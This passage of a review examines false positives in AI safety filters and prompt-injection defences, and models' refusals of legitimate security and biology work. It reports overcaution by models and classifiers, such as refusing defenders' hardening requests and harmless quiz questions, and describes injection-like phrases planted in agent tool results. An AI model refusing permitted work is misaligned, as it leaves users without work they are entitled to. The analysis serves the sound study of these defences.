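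Kholkar and Ahuja also trained their own detectors, called CaptureGuard, for three of the settings, using prompts made the same way as the test prompts. These detectors flagged between 0% and 2.05% of the harmless prompts and missed almost no attacks. But on NotInject, CaptureGuard flagged 21% of the sentences, compared with 13% for InjecGuard. Harmless training examples with trigger words seem to help most with texts that closely resemble them.

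### Trigger words beside security terms

Li and Zhao ran the experiment closest to the problem of security documents. They gave 61 harmless technical texts to models trained with StruQ or SecAlign and counted how often the models themselves refused, without a separate filter. Llama 3 trained with StruQ refused 70.5% of the texts, the SecAlign model refused 24.6%, and the original model refused none.

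About half of the texts use a trigger word in a general technical context, such as an instruction to override a timeout setting. The other half put trigger words beside security terms, such as advice to "bypass certificate validation in development environments". Certificate validation confirms a server's identity, and developers often turn it off on test machines. StruQ refused both kinds at about the same rate, 21 of 30 general texts and 22 of 31 security texts. SecAlign refused 1 general text and 14 security texts. On Mistral, SecAlign refused 2 general texts and 20 security texts.

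Li and Zhao conclude that SecAlign responds to the combination of a trigger word and a security setting. The difference is too large to be chance, but their design has no third group of texts with security terms and no trigger word, so the security terms alone could be responsible. The texts also differ in content, because skipping a security check is closer to what an attacker would do than changing a timeout is.

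The percentages also aren't ordinary false-positive rates. Li and Zhao drew the texts from a first run of 1,000 prompts, and they define this group as texts that the original model completed and a defence-trained model refused. They therefore appear to have selected the texts using the same refusals they then counted. If so, the original model's 0% follows from the selection, and the trained models' rates are much higher than they would be on a typical set of harmless texts.

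Another run in the paper used 1,000 prompts, 500 of them harmless. If the 61 texts were all the harmless ones, out of 500, that at least one trained model refused, StruQ's 43 refusals would be a rate of 8.6%. The selection could also distort the contrast between general and security texts, since Li and Zhao don't report how many of each kind they started with.

Some figures in the same set of results can't come from 61 texts. Li and Zhao report a refusal rate of 54.5% for StruQ on Mistral, but 33 refusals out of 61 would be 54.1% and 34 would be 55.7%. They report 0.6% for Llama 3.1 and 0.2% for Meta SecAlign, a version of SecAlign that Meta trained on that model, but a single refusal out of 61 would be 1.6%. Those two figures match the run with 500 harmless prompts, where they would be three refusals and one. Meta SecAlign's apparent advantage over the other trained models therefore comes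 from comparing results from two different tests.

### Classifiers that look for harm

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran NotInject on eight general safety classifiers. These judge whether a text is harmful, so they have more in common with misuse classifiers than with injection detectors, which look for instructions. The table gives the number of false positives among the 113 sentences at each level.

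| Classifier | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 2 (1.77%) | 6 (5.31%) | 12 (10.62%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 (0.88%) | 4 (3.54%) |
| WildGuard | 1 (0.88%) | 1 (0.88%) | 3 (2.65%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 (2.65%) |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 (1.77%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.88%) |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

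These rates are far below those of most injection detectors. Granite Guardian's rise from 2 to 12 is unlikely to be chance, but Qwen3Guard's rise from 0 to 4 could be. Six of the eight classifiers had more false positives with three trigger words than with one, and two had none at all, so the effect is common but avoidable. (Zero out of 339 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%.)

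LLaDA-Guard is Lek and colleagues' own classifier. Most classifiers read a text and predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe", which a few striking words can determine. LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the text itself would be under each label and compares the two:

score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

A positive score means that the text fits the label "unsafe" better. Every word contributes to both probabilities, so a single word should have less influence. This may explain LLaDA-Guard's result, but ShieldGemma works in the usual way and also flagged nothing. ShieldGemma's result of zero flags is less impressive because two of the three sizes that Lek and colleagues tested on other benchmarks averaged an F1 of only about 35%, against 85% for LLaDA-Guard.

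Alarming words also cause false positives in LLaDA-Guard, which flagged 12% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, a collection of questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. A classifier trained to detect harm probably treats "exploit" and "payload" more like "kill" than like "ignore", so a good score on NotInject is limited evidence that it will handle security vocabulary correctly.

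These results are hard to extend to the misuse classifiers of Anthropic or OpenAI, because the shortcuts a classifier learns depend on its training examples, which neither company publishes. If a company trained its classifier on many harmless malware reports, the word "payload" would be a poor guide to the label, so the classifier would gain little by relying on it. Anthropic also builds classifiers from Claude models, which are probably much larger than most of the models in these tests. Size alone may not solve the problem, since GPT-4o flagged 21% of the sentences with three trigger words.

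Testing a filter on its own can also overstate how much it harms users. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) criticises Li and Liu's line of work for treating excessive blocking as a property of the filter, and argues that the filter's share of the reported harm isn't fixed. For example, a false positive makes little difference to the user if the model behind the filter would have declined the harmless request anyway.

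### Trigger phrases in tool results

Li and Zhao also planted phrases in the tool results of AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in which an agent handles office files, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace messages. Each tool result had a 30% chance of receiving one of 50 phrases that resemble attacks. Models trained with StruQ and SecAlign generally did worse than the original models, but the planted phrases can't explain much of the difference.

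Many of the failures came before the agent had read any tool result. The SecAlign version of Llama 3 refused at the first step in 47% of tasks, and the StruQ version produced an unusable tool call in 69%. The original model failed at that step in 3%. When asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, the SecAlign version replied that it couldn't access files, although its instructions listed tools for this.

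Li and Zhao compare trained models with original ones, so their figures combine the effect of the phrases with the damage that training had already done. The phrases may have caused some later failures, but measuring that would require comparing the same trained model on the same tasks with and without them.

A separate run suggests that the trigger phrases had little effect on at least one model. Li and Zhao gave Meta SecAlign the same tasks and marked all tool results as untrusted input. An automatic scan found trigger phrases in the tool results of 24.7% of the tasks. Meta SecAlign refused none of the tasks, gave no warnings and completed 89.7% of them.

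The same marking did affect refusals outside the agent tasks. Meta SecAlign refused 0.2% of 500 harmless prompts (about 1) when they arrived as ordinary user messages and 3.6% (about 18) when they arrived as untrusted input. This is a rare test of whether the apparent source of a text matters. But the training is meant to stop a model from obeying requests in untrusted input, so some of the extra refusals may be intended behaviour.

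A tool result also comes later in the context than the request that led to it, and position can matter regardless of vocabulary. Li and colleagues put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. With StruQ training, Mistral failed to answer 2.4% of the first questions and 62.2% of the second. With SecAlign, the figures were 1.1% and 89.6%. Llama 3 showed a similar pattern, but its prompts put the second question in a field for untrusted data, so its training partly explains why it ignored that question. That explanation doesn't apply to Mistral, because its prompts put both questions in the user's message.

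*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tests injection detectors on tool results that contain no injections. The detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0% to over 90%. On AgentDojo, ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the results and PIGuard (the later name of Li and Liu's detector) flagged 29.5%. The two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% and 0.0%.

These error rates compound because an agent usually reads several results in one task. If a task has three results and each independently has a 30.1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.699³, or about 66%. ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69.1% of the actual tasks, and PIGuard 59.8%.

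Li and Liu retrained their detector, PIGuard, to depend less on trigger words. This worked on NotInject, but PIGuard still flagged almost a third of harmless tool results. The flagged results contained no instructions, and a typical one just confirmed a password.

The format of the text may matter as much as the words. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of the tool results in τ-bench, another set of agent tasks, which are structured records in JSON format. A detector trained on few harmless records of this kind could learn to treat the format as a reason to flag text, just as it could with a word. A developer who tests a detector only on ordinary prose would not discover the problem.

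The harm from a false positive also depends on what happens after the flag. The figures for stopped tasks are based on the assumption that any flag ends the task. Claude Code's injection detector passes the text on with a warning, so the agent could continue after a false positive.

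## Refusals of real defensive work and expert-labelled tasks

The trigger-word experiments used short sentences that researchers or a language model wrote for the tests. Working defenders write longer, messier requests, and answering some of them would also help an attacker.

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how often models refuse such requests. It defined a model's false refusal rate as the share of harmless prompts that the model misclassifies as unsafe and refuses, and measured it on "borderline" security prompts, which look malicious but aren't. Several models refused fewer than 15% of them, while CodeLlama-70B, a Meta model for programming, refused 70%. However, the prompts were again artificial.

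### Requests from a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models refused requests from authorised defenders. The 2,390 single-message requests came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%. The overall rate was 12.2%. All three models date from 2024, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

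The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained at least one of eleven security words, including "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "bypass", and 11.2% of the rest. By task, they refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing a system's settings to close off attacks), 34.3% of those about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis.

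The gap between 30.5% and 11.2% doesn't measure the effect of the words themselves. Campbell and colleagues call the requests without the words "semantically equivalent", but they didn't pair up requests that ask for the same thing. A student who writes "exploit" may well be asking for an exploit, and that could be the reason for a refusal. In an appendix, they set out to remove the security words from refused requests and send them again, which would have been a fair test. But their rewriting instruction is to remove claims of authorisation and keep the technical terms.

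The method of detecting refusals may also exaggerate the gap. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it matched any of a list of patterns, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about firewall rules could easily match by mentioning that they block potentially malicious traffic. This may partly explain why system hardening came out worst, even though it is among the tasks least useful to attackers.

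Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The program flagged 50% of them as refusals and the researchers 35%, and the two agreed on 80%. So 35 of the program's 100 flags were wrong, and it missed 5 real refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper limits. But the program flagged only 12.2% of all answers, so flagged answers must have been heavily overrepresented among the 200. If the program also missed 5 in every 100 unflagged answers in the full set, its misses would roughly cancel out its false alarms.

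### Words or nearness in meaning

The published rates imply that only about 118 of the 2,390 requests contained any of the eleven security words. The models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refusals, seven out of eight of the total, were of requests that contained none of these words.

Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests a model would refuse. One classifier used each request's embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Another used only keyword features, which recorded whether a request contained a security word and whether it claimed authorisation.

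They scored the predictions by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The embeddings reached 0.827 and the keyword features only 0.572.

That low figure seems to contradict the finding that refusals nearly tripled when a security word was present, but the two are compatible. For a single yes-or-no feature, with ties counted as half,

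AUC = (1 + share of refused requests with the feature − share of answered requests with it) / 2.

About 12.4% of the refused requests and 3.9% of the answered ones contained a security word, so the presence of such a word predicts refusal with an AUC of 0.54. A security word can greatly raise the risk of refusal for the few requests that contain one, but it doesn't help predict the outcome of the other 95%.

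A simple word list therefore can't explain most of these refusals. Campbell and colleagues think the models had learned to refuse requests that are close in meaning to harmful ones. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how close any request was to a harmful text. An embedding also reflects a request's topic, length and style, and any of these could have improved the predictions.

Refused requests clustered together. Models had refused 32.7% of the ten nearest neighbours of a refused request, compared with 12.3% for an answered request. But the clusters could also come from students under attack asking for the same thing several times in slightly different words.

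Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested similarity in meaning more directly. They had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of harmful requests used to train models to refuse. A request for steps to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to get the documents out legally and securely. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless version three times, each time moving further from the original.

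In one training set-up, a small Llama 3 model refused 71.4% of the harmless versions, 70.6% of the light paraphrases, 64.3% of the looser ones and 45.4% of the most distant, which kept little more than the general aim. Before training, it had refused fewer than 4% of each group. Refusals fell much more when the content changed than when only the wording did. However, the most distant versions also lost many of the original words, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of wording from that of meaning.

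*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) examines how models such as Llama 3 represent prompts internally. The representations of harmless prompts that the models refused overlapped with those of malicious prompts.

These results come from models trained to refuse. A separate misuse classifier could behave differently, but developers train both kinds of model on labelled examples. If similarity in meaning matters most, a malware report is at risk because of its subject, however it is worded.

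### Agents working on real code

In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models as agents on 430 tasks, each built around a real piece of vulnerable software or a competition puzzle. Each task has three phases, and the agent starts each phase with a fresh context. In the analysis phase, it reads the source code and must find and explain a vulnerability. In the proof-of-concept phase, it also receives a description of the flaw and must demonstrate it minimally, for example with a file that crashes the program. In the exploit phase, it must turn the flaw into an attack, such as running its own commands on the target.

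Analysis counts as safe and exploits as unsafe, but proofs of concept vary, so three security experts gave each one a Task Weaponization Score. A higher score means less work remains to turn a minimal proof of concept into a real attack.

| Score | What the proof of concept provides | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw exists, such as a crash | 99 |
| 2 | Limited control, such as a small overwrite of memory | 58 |
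| 3 | A dangerous capability that still needs work before an attack | 80 |
| 4 | Unauthorised access or damage, at once or after trivial changes | 193 |

Saebo and colleagues treat scores 1 and 2 as safe, which makes 587 safe requests and 703 unsafe ones.

Two experts rating the same task gave it the same score only 52.5% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.615. The experts agreed more often on whether a task was safe or unsafe, matching in 82.4% of pairs of ratings. In the remaining pairs, about one in six, one expert would have allowed a task that the other would have blocked, so no filter could satisfy both.

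An experiment by Saebo and colleagues supports drawing the line after score 2. They asked two models to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept to start from, and having one clearly helped only at score 3 and above. At score 3, it raised one model's successes from 14 of 24 to 17 and the other's from 11 to 18. At score 4, successes rose from 15 of 27 to 26 and from 21 to 26.

Seven of the ten models are closed, meaning they are available only through a provider's service. Five of these refused every unsafe request, but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The five were Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. None of them allowed any proof of concept, even the 157 that the experts had rated 1 or 2.

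The five models differed mainly in how they treated analysis. GPT-6 Astra refused only 5 of the 430 analysis requests. Opus 5.5's overall refusal rate implies that it refused about 209, almost half. Anthropic's published policy allows Opus 5.5 to search source code for vulnerabilities, so most of these refusals look like false positives by the company's own standard. One possible reason is that in 240 of the tasks the agent could also interact with a running copy of the vulnerable program, which may have looked like penetration testing.

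The other two closed models let some unsafe requests through and were not much better at telling the two kinds apart. Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk proofs of concept but only 75.8% of the higher-risk ones, the reverse of the order expected from the scores. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 3.8% of the lower-risk ones and 12.8% of the higher-risk ones.

The remaining three models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Across 1,290 phases, GLM 5.3 refused nothing, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five times and MiMo V2.6 Pro ten times. Refusing so rarely makes them attractive to defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, switched to open-weight models while responding to an intrusion in July 2026. But the three models also succeeded at 59% to 64% of the unsafe tasks whose results Saebo and colleagues could check.

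Each model had only one attempt at each phase. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three of five runs, so a single attempt is weak evidence of how a model handles any one task. Having only one attempt matters less for totals over hundreds of tasks.

### Whether a filter or the model refused

Filters produced almost all of the closed models' refusals. Saebo and colleagues told each agent to write a special marker if it declined a task for safety reasons, and they separately recorded stops and fallbacks imposed by the provider's service. Of 5,614 refusals, 5,586 (99.5%) came from the provider and 28 from the models themselves. MiMo's ten refusals also came from a filter, run by the company that hosted the model for the test.

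Most refusals in the student competition study probably came from the model rather than a filter, because the study's patterns match sentences that a model writes, such as "I can't help with that". Comparing its 12.2% with the newer rates therefore wouldn't tell us much about whether filters have become stricter. The 99.5% figure doesn't show that the models were willing to help, because when a filter stops a request early, we can't see what the model would have done.

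The timing of the blocks gives some indication of their cause. Of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals, 863 were immediate, presumably before the agent had read any code, so the task instructions alone must have triggered them. Opus 4.8 used about 247,000 tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) on average before a refusal. By then the context contained files, command output and the model's own work, any of which could have triggered the filter. In eight cases, Opus 4.8 had already saved a working proof of concept or exploit in its folder before it was blocked.

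Saebo and colleagues also tested whether earlier security work in the context leads to more blocks. GPT-5.6 Terra attempted 50 of the tasks twice, once with a fresh context for each phase and once with all three phases in a single session. Filter stops fell from 43 with fresh contexts to 35 in the single session, but the model's own refusals rose from 1 to 6, so the total hardly changed, from 44 to 41.

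Leaving a vulnerability analysis in the context didn't make the filter stricter in this test. But the test was a single run, and GPT-5.6 Terra's filter was by far the most lenient of any closed model in the study. A stricter filter might react differently to the same history.

### Stated and verified authorisation

In the student competition, the models were more likely to refuse requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the writer was on the blue team (the defending side). They refused 21.8% of these requests and 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote the refused requests without these statements, the refusal rate for the group that had originally mentioned authorisation fell to 13.7%.

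Chance could account for part of that fall. A model doesn't always respond to the same request in the same way, so resending refused requests unchanged would turn some refusals into answers. Campbell and colleagues don't report testing this. Their highest rate, 50% for requests with both a security word and a claim of authorisation, comes from only about ten requests.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment outside security. Four small open-weight models received the same harmless prompts, on subjects such as violence and illegal acts, with and without an opening like "I am a defense lawyer". The opening raised refusals by a factor of 2 to 20 in three of the models, while Qwen 3 hardly refused anything either way. On English paragraphs from real Swiss court cases, a claim to work for a supreme court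 raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0%. Gemma 4, which had refused more often with the opening in the first test, refused almost none of the court paragraphs.

Larger and newer systems react less consistently to claims about who the user is or what the task is for. Saebo and colleagues tested five models on 50 tasks, opening requests with a statement that the user was a student on a security course, a company's security engineer or a penetration tester with written authorisation, or that the task was part of a benchmark. Three of the models barely reacted.

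Opus 5.5 allowed 53.4% of safe requests without a statement of the task's purpose and between 37.0% and 50.7% with one. Almost all of its refusals were fallbacks, so the classifier probably reacted to the statement, although ordinary variation between runs could explain the smallest drop. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive with a statement, and its refusals of unsafe requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%. Explaining a task's purpose may therefore make refusals more or less likely, depending on the system.

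Authorisation is harder for users to fake when it comes from the software running the agent. *SudoBench* (2026) tests this kind of authorisation on general tasks, not security work. When the software supplied the missing context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 60.0% of authorised requests, up from 31.9%. Even with reliable information about permission, four other models completed only 33% to 61% of authorised requests, though they refused at least 98% of unauthorised ones.

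Providers can instead verify users in advance. In October 2026, Anthropic divided its verification program into three tiers. The lowest is open to individuals who prove their identity. It covers malware analysis, incident response and validating vulnerabilities, which often requires a proof of concept. The higher tiers are only for organisations and add penetration testing and exploit development. Anthropic warns that its filters may still block permitted work.

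OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, reduces refusals for approved users, but OpenAI still applies its standard safeguards to GPT-6.1 Terra unless the developer's request turns on the special access. Saebo and colleagues don't mention using either program, so their results probably show what an unverified user would experience.

### When a refusal may be right

Some requests from defenders would be just as useful to an attacker. One student wanted a tool for training a competition team that would scan every web application on a network and try default passwords every five seconds. Llama refused, then helped with a version of the request that left out some of the context. It is hard to say which response was the mistake.

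Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that a refusal should depend on the technical content of a request, because attackers can lie about their purpose. Their main example is a request to download files with names like "password" from a company's cloud storage and then delete the access logs. Three leading models refused the request when it opened with a malicious statement and complied when it didn't, although the requested actions were the same in both cases.

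They propose rating each request on how much of an attack it would carry out, how much harm could follow, how much expertise it involves, how much it would benefit a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for it. System hardening would rate well because it offers a large defensive benefit and little risk. But Linder and colleagues found that experts sometimes disagreed on the ratings, as they did over weaponization scores. Rating requests one at a time also misses attackers who split an attack into harmless-looking steps.

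Refusing too little is also a problem. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), six models refused at most 5% of offensive security tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused none. If the answering model rarely refuses such work, a provider that wants to block it has to rely on filters.

The number of errors in Saebo and colleagues' results also depends on what a provider means to block. Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits partly because attackers can build them from public vulnerability reports, and a proof of concept written from a published description is a step toward such an exploit. If a provider means to block every proof of concept, the five strict models' refusals in that phase were all correct, and only their refusals of analysis count as errors. GPT-6 Astra's error rate on safe requests then falls from 28% to about 1%, but Opus 5.5's falls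 only from 62% to 49%.

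## Measured false-positive rates of deployed filters

Saebo and colleagues chose tasks close to what providers mean to block, so a strict filter was bound to stop many of them. Most people who read or write about security do work less like what providers mean to block, and figures for them are scarce. Providers publish a few for their own traffic, and outsiders can send harmless questions to a filter and count how many it blocks.

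### A quiz for Fable 5's filter

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a June 2026 test of this kind. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions that developers use to test language models. The tester sent each question to Fable 5 through Claude Code in a fresh session, with an instruction to reply only with the letter of the answer. A script counted a question as blocked if Claude Code returned an error about Anthropic's usage policy.

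The filter blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval for each rate.

| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45–92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32–84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27–79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
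| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0–8% |

The 36% depends entirely on the choice of subjects. With four more like philosophy, the same filter would have scored 24%.

The filter blocked a question about natural selection in giraffes and another about how many phases can be in equilibrium in a mixture of three components. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company had arranged for most requests about biology and chemistry to fall back to Opus 4.8 for the time being. The tester concluded that the filter was misfiring because it couldn't distinguish biological research from any mention of biology, but Anthropic probably hadn't intended it to make that distinction. The giraffe question was harmless, so the block was a false positive, but it resulted from the safety margin rather than a misreading of the question.

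The tester also emphasized that the filter's rate was higher on high-school biology than on virology. With 15 questions per subject, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

For security documents, the important row is computer security. If the filter blocks a share p of such questions, the chance that it blocks none of 15 is (1 − p)¹⁵. The usual 95% range excludes rates that would make so low a count less than 2.5% likely, so its upper end comes from

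(1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.22.

This result is therefore consistent with a filter that blocks anywhere from none to one in five security questions. The calculation also treats the 15 questions as a random sample, though they were the first 15 on the list. Even so, the result rules out blocking nearly as frequent as that for biology, and it fits Anthropic's stated policy that certifications and education are benign.

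The quiz is much weaker evidence about malware reports. An exam question is a sentence or two about a concept, while a report can contain dozens of passages with code, commands and log lines. The tester suggested that the cyber classifier might react more to code and operational detail than to concepts, but this couldn't be checked with the quiz. The model also answered with a single letter, so a classifier checking its output had almost nothing to assess. Each question had its own session, so the context contained no earlier files or tool results.

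The result is also old. Fable 5 was available for only four days that June, so the tester measured the filter Anthropic had launched with. In July Anthropic added the classifier that flags more harmless coding and debugging, and has since loosened the filters several times. The filters could now flag computer security questions slightly more often or just as often, but they almost certainly flag high-school biology questions less often.

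### Blocks in benchmark scores

Organisations that rank models ran into the same filter when they tried to score Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, collects their results. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions.

Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 twice, first accepting the answers Opus 4.8 gave after a fallback and then counting every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. The difference between the two GPQA scores is the share of questions that the filter stopped and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the filter stopped at least 37.6% of the questions. That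 is close to the quiz's 36% by coincidence of subject matter.

Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. This matches the quiz result for biology but seems to contradict the 0 out of 15 for cybersecurity. The most likely explanation is that the questions differed. In many cybersecurity benchmarks, the model has to find or exploit weaknesses, which Anthropic meant to block, whereas MMLU tests whether it knows what a term means. A refusal rate for cybersecurity is of little use unless the tester describes the questions.

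Agents' Last Exam consists of long tasks, so it is closer to the work of someone whose agent reads files and runs programs. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, with some switches to Opus 4.8 partway through. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those that involved a switch, for a combined pass rate of 22.0%. If the combined rate is a simple average over all tasks, only about 15% of them can have involved a switch, so the 35% may count something broader. The gap in pass rates can't be attributed entirely to Opus 4.8 being the weaker model, because the tasks that involved a switch may have been harder.

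Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* provides a cleaner comparison, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. When Fable's cyber safeguards interrupted a task, Opus 4.8 took over. Some of the 5.1-point gap may be noise, but the safeguards probably interrupted more than 5.1% of the tasks, because Opus 4.8 would have solved some of them.

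### Providers' figures and their denominators

Anthropic has published four sets of figures for Fable since June. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the newest set, which comes from early testing of Fable 5.2 in Claude Code, Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work) and Anthropic's chat app.

| Date | Model | Published figure | Compared with |
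|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions | All sessions, on any subject |
| August 2026 | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Earlier biology fallbacks across Anthropic's products |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions | Cyber interventions per Claude Code session on Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks: 60% fewer for cyber, 40% fewer for biology | Blocks on Fable 5.1 in three products |

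Only the June figure is a rate, since the others are reductions from a starting point that Anthropic hasn't published. A 60% reduction could mean that a security team's interrupted sessions fell from 50 in 100 to 20 in 100, or from 1 in 100 to 1 in 250.

The June figure isn't a false-positive rate either, because it counts correct blocks along with mistaken ones and divides by all sessions, most of which have nothing to do with a blocked subject. Such an average can hide much higher block rates in particular fields. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist would have hit the filter in nearly every session while the average across all sessions stayed below 5%.

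A filter's false-positive rate is also much higher when measured per session than per request. If a session contains 30 requests and each has the same independent chance of being blocked, a filter that interrupts 5% of sessions blocks only about 0.17% of requests. A reader who compares one provider's rate per session with another's rate per request could be wrong by a factor of about 30.

In August, Anthropic announced an 85% fall in biology-related fallbacks. Its September announcement described the same reduction as an 85% fall in how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Only the first figure counts a virologist's requests that still fall back. Both figures can be true if such professionals account for few of the fallbacks, but those professionals should expect far less than an 85% improvement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost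 structures and safeguards* (2026) applied the figure to medical or biology questions in general, which is broader than the September wording.

To get this reduction, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts to comment. It then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Li and Liu had similarly reduced false positives on trigger words by adding harmless examples. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a miss rate to compare with the 85%.

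Anthropic also describes the September figure for cybersecurity in two ways, once as 60% fewer false positives and once as about 60% fewer interventions per session. These aren't the same, because part of the fall comes from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had partly restricted on Fable 5. Removing that restriction reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless text from harmful.

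The comparison is with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably included the July classifier. If so, some of the improvement may only have reversed July's increase in blocked coding work. Anthropic makes a stronger claim in its system card for Fable 5.1, that the safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but gives no number. The safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

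If the 60% reductions for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 applied to the same traffic, Fable 5.2 would produce 16 cyber blocks for every 100 from Fable 5 (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). The real number could be quite different, because the first reduction covers only Claude Code and the second covers three products. Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as robust as those of Fable 5.1.

The November figures also hint at how the blocks divide between subjects. If cyber and biology accounted for all of Fable 5.1's blocks, and a share s of them were cyber, then

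0.60 × s + 0.40 × (1 − s) = 0.55, so s = 0.75.

About three quarters of the blocks would have been for cybersecurity. That share could easily be anywhere from half upwards, because all three percentages are rounded and Anthropic has other classifiers. Still, cybersecurity probably caused more interruptions than biology by the autumn.

Anthropic's billing rules suggest the same thing. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for early refusals in biology but not in cybersecurity. It charges for refusals in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that reason applies to cyberattacks too, so it probably exempts cybersecurity because of the number of false positives. But the rule refers to "low volumes of false positives", not low rates. Far more people use Claude for programming than for biology, so a cyber classifier with the same error rate would make many more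 errors in total.

OpenAI appears to have published no comparable rate. When it announced Astra on 1 September, it warned that the system "may occasionally flag legitimate activity as potential cyber misuse or unauthorized behavior", according to the announcement as quoted by Kelly in *Claude Fable 5.1*. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Kelly's company sells software for controlling agents and has an interest in stressing such problems, but the quoted warnings are OpenAI's own. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra refused 28% of the safe security requests, which is hard to reconcile with "occasionally" unless OpenAI was referring to all of its users or regards many of those refusals as correct.

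### Test prompts and live conversations

A provider can measure false positives exactly on a test set because it knows which items are harmless. Live traffic has no labels, so someone has to review the flagged conversations, and the two measurements can differ.

In 2025 Anthropic described a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons that it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The agency supplied a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to write the classifier and generate hundreds of artificial test prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

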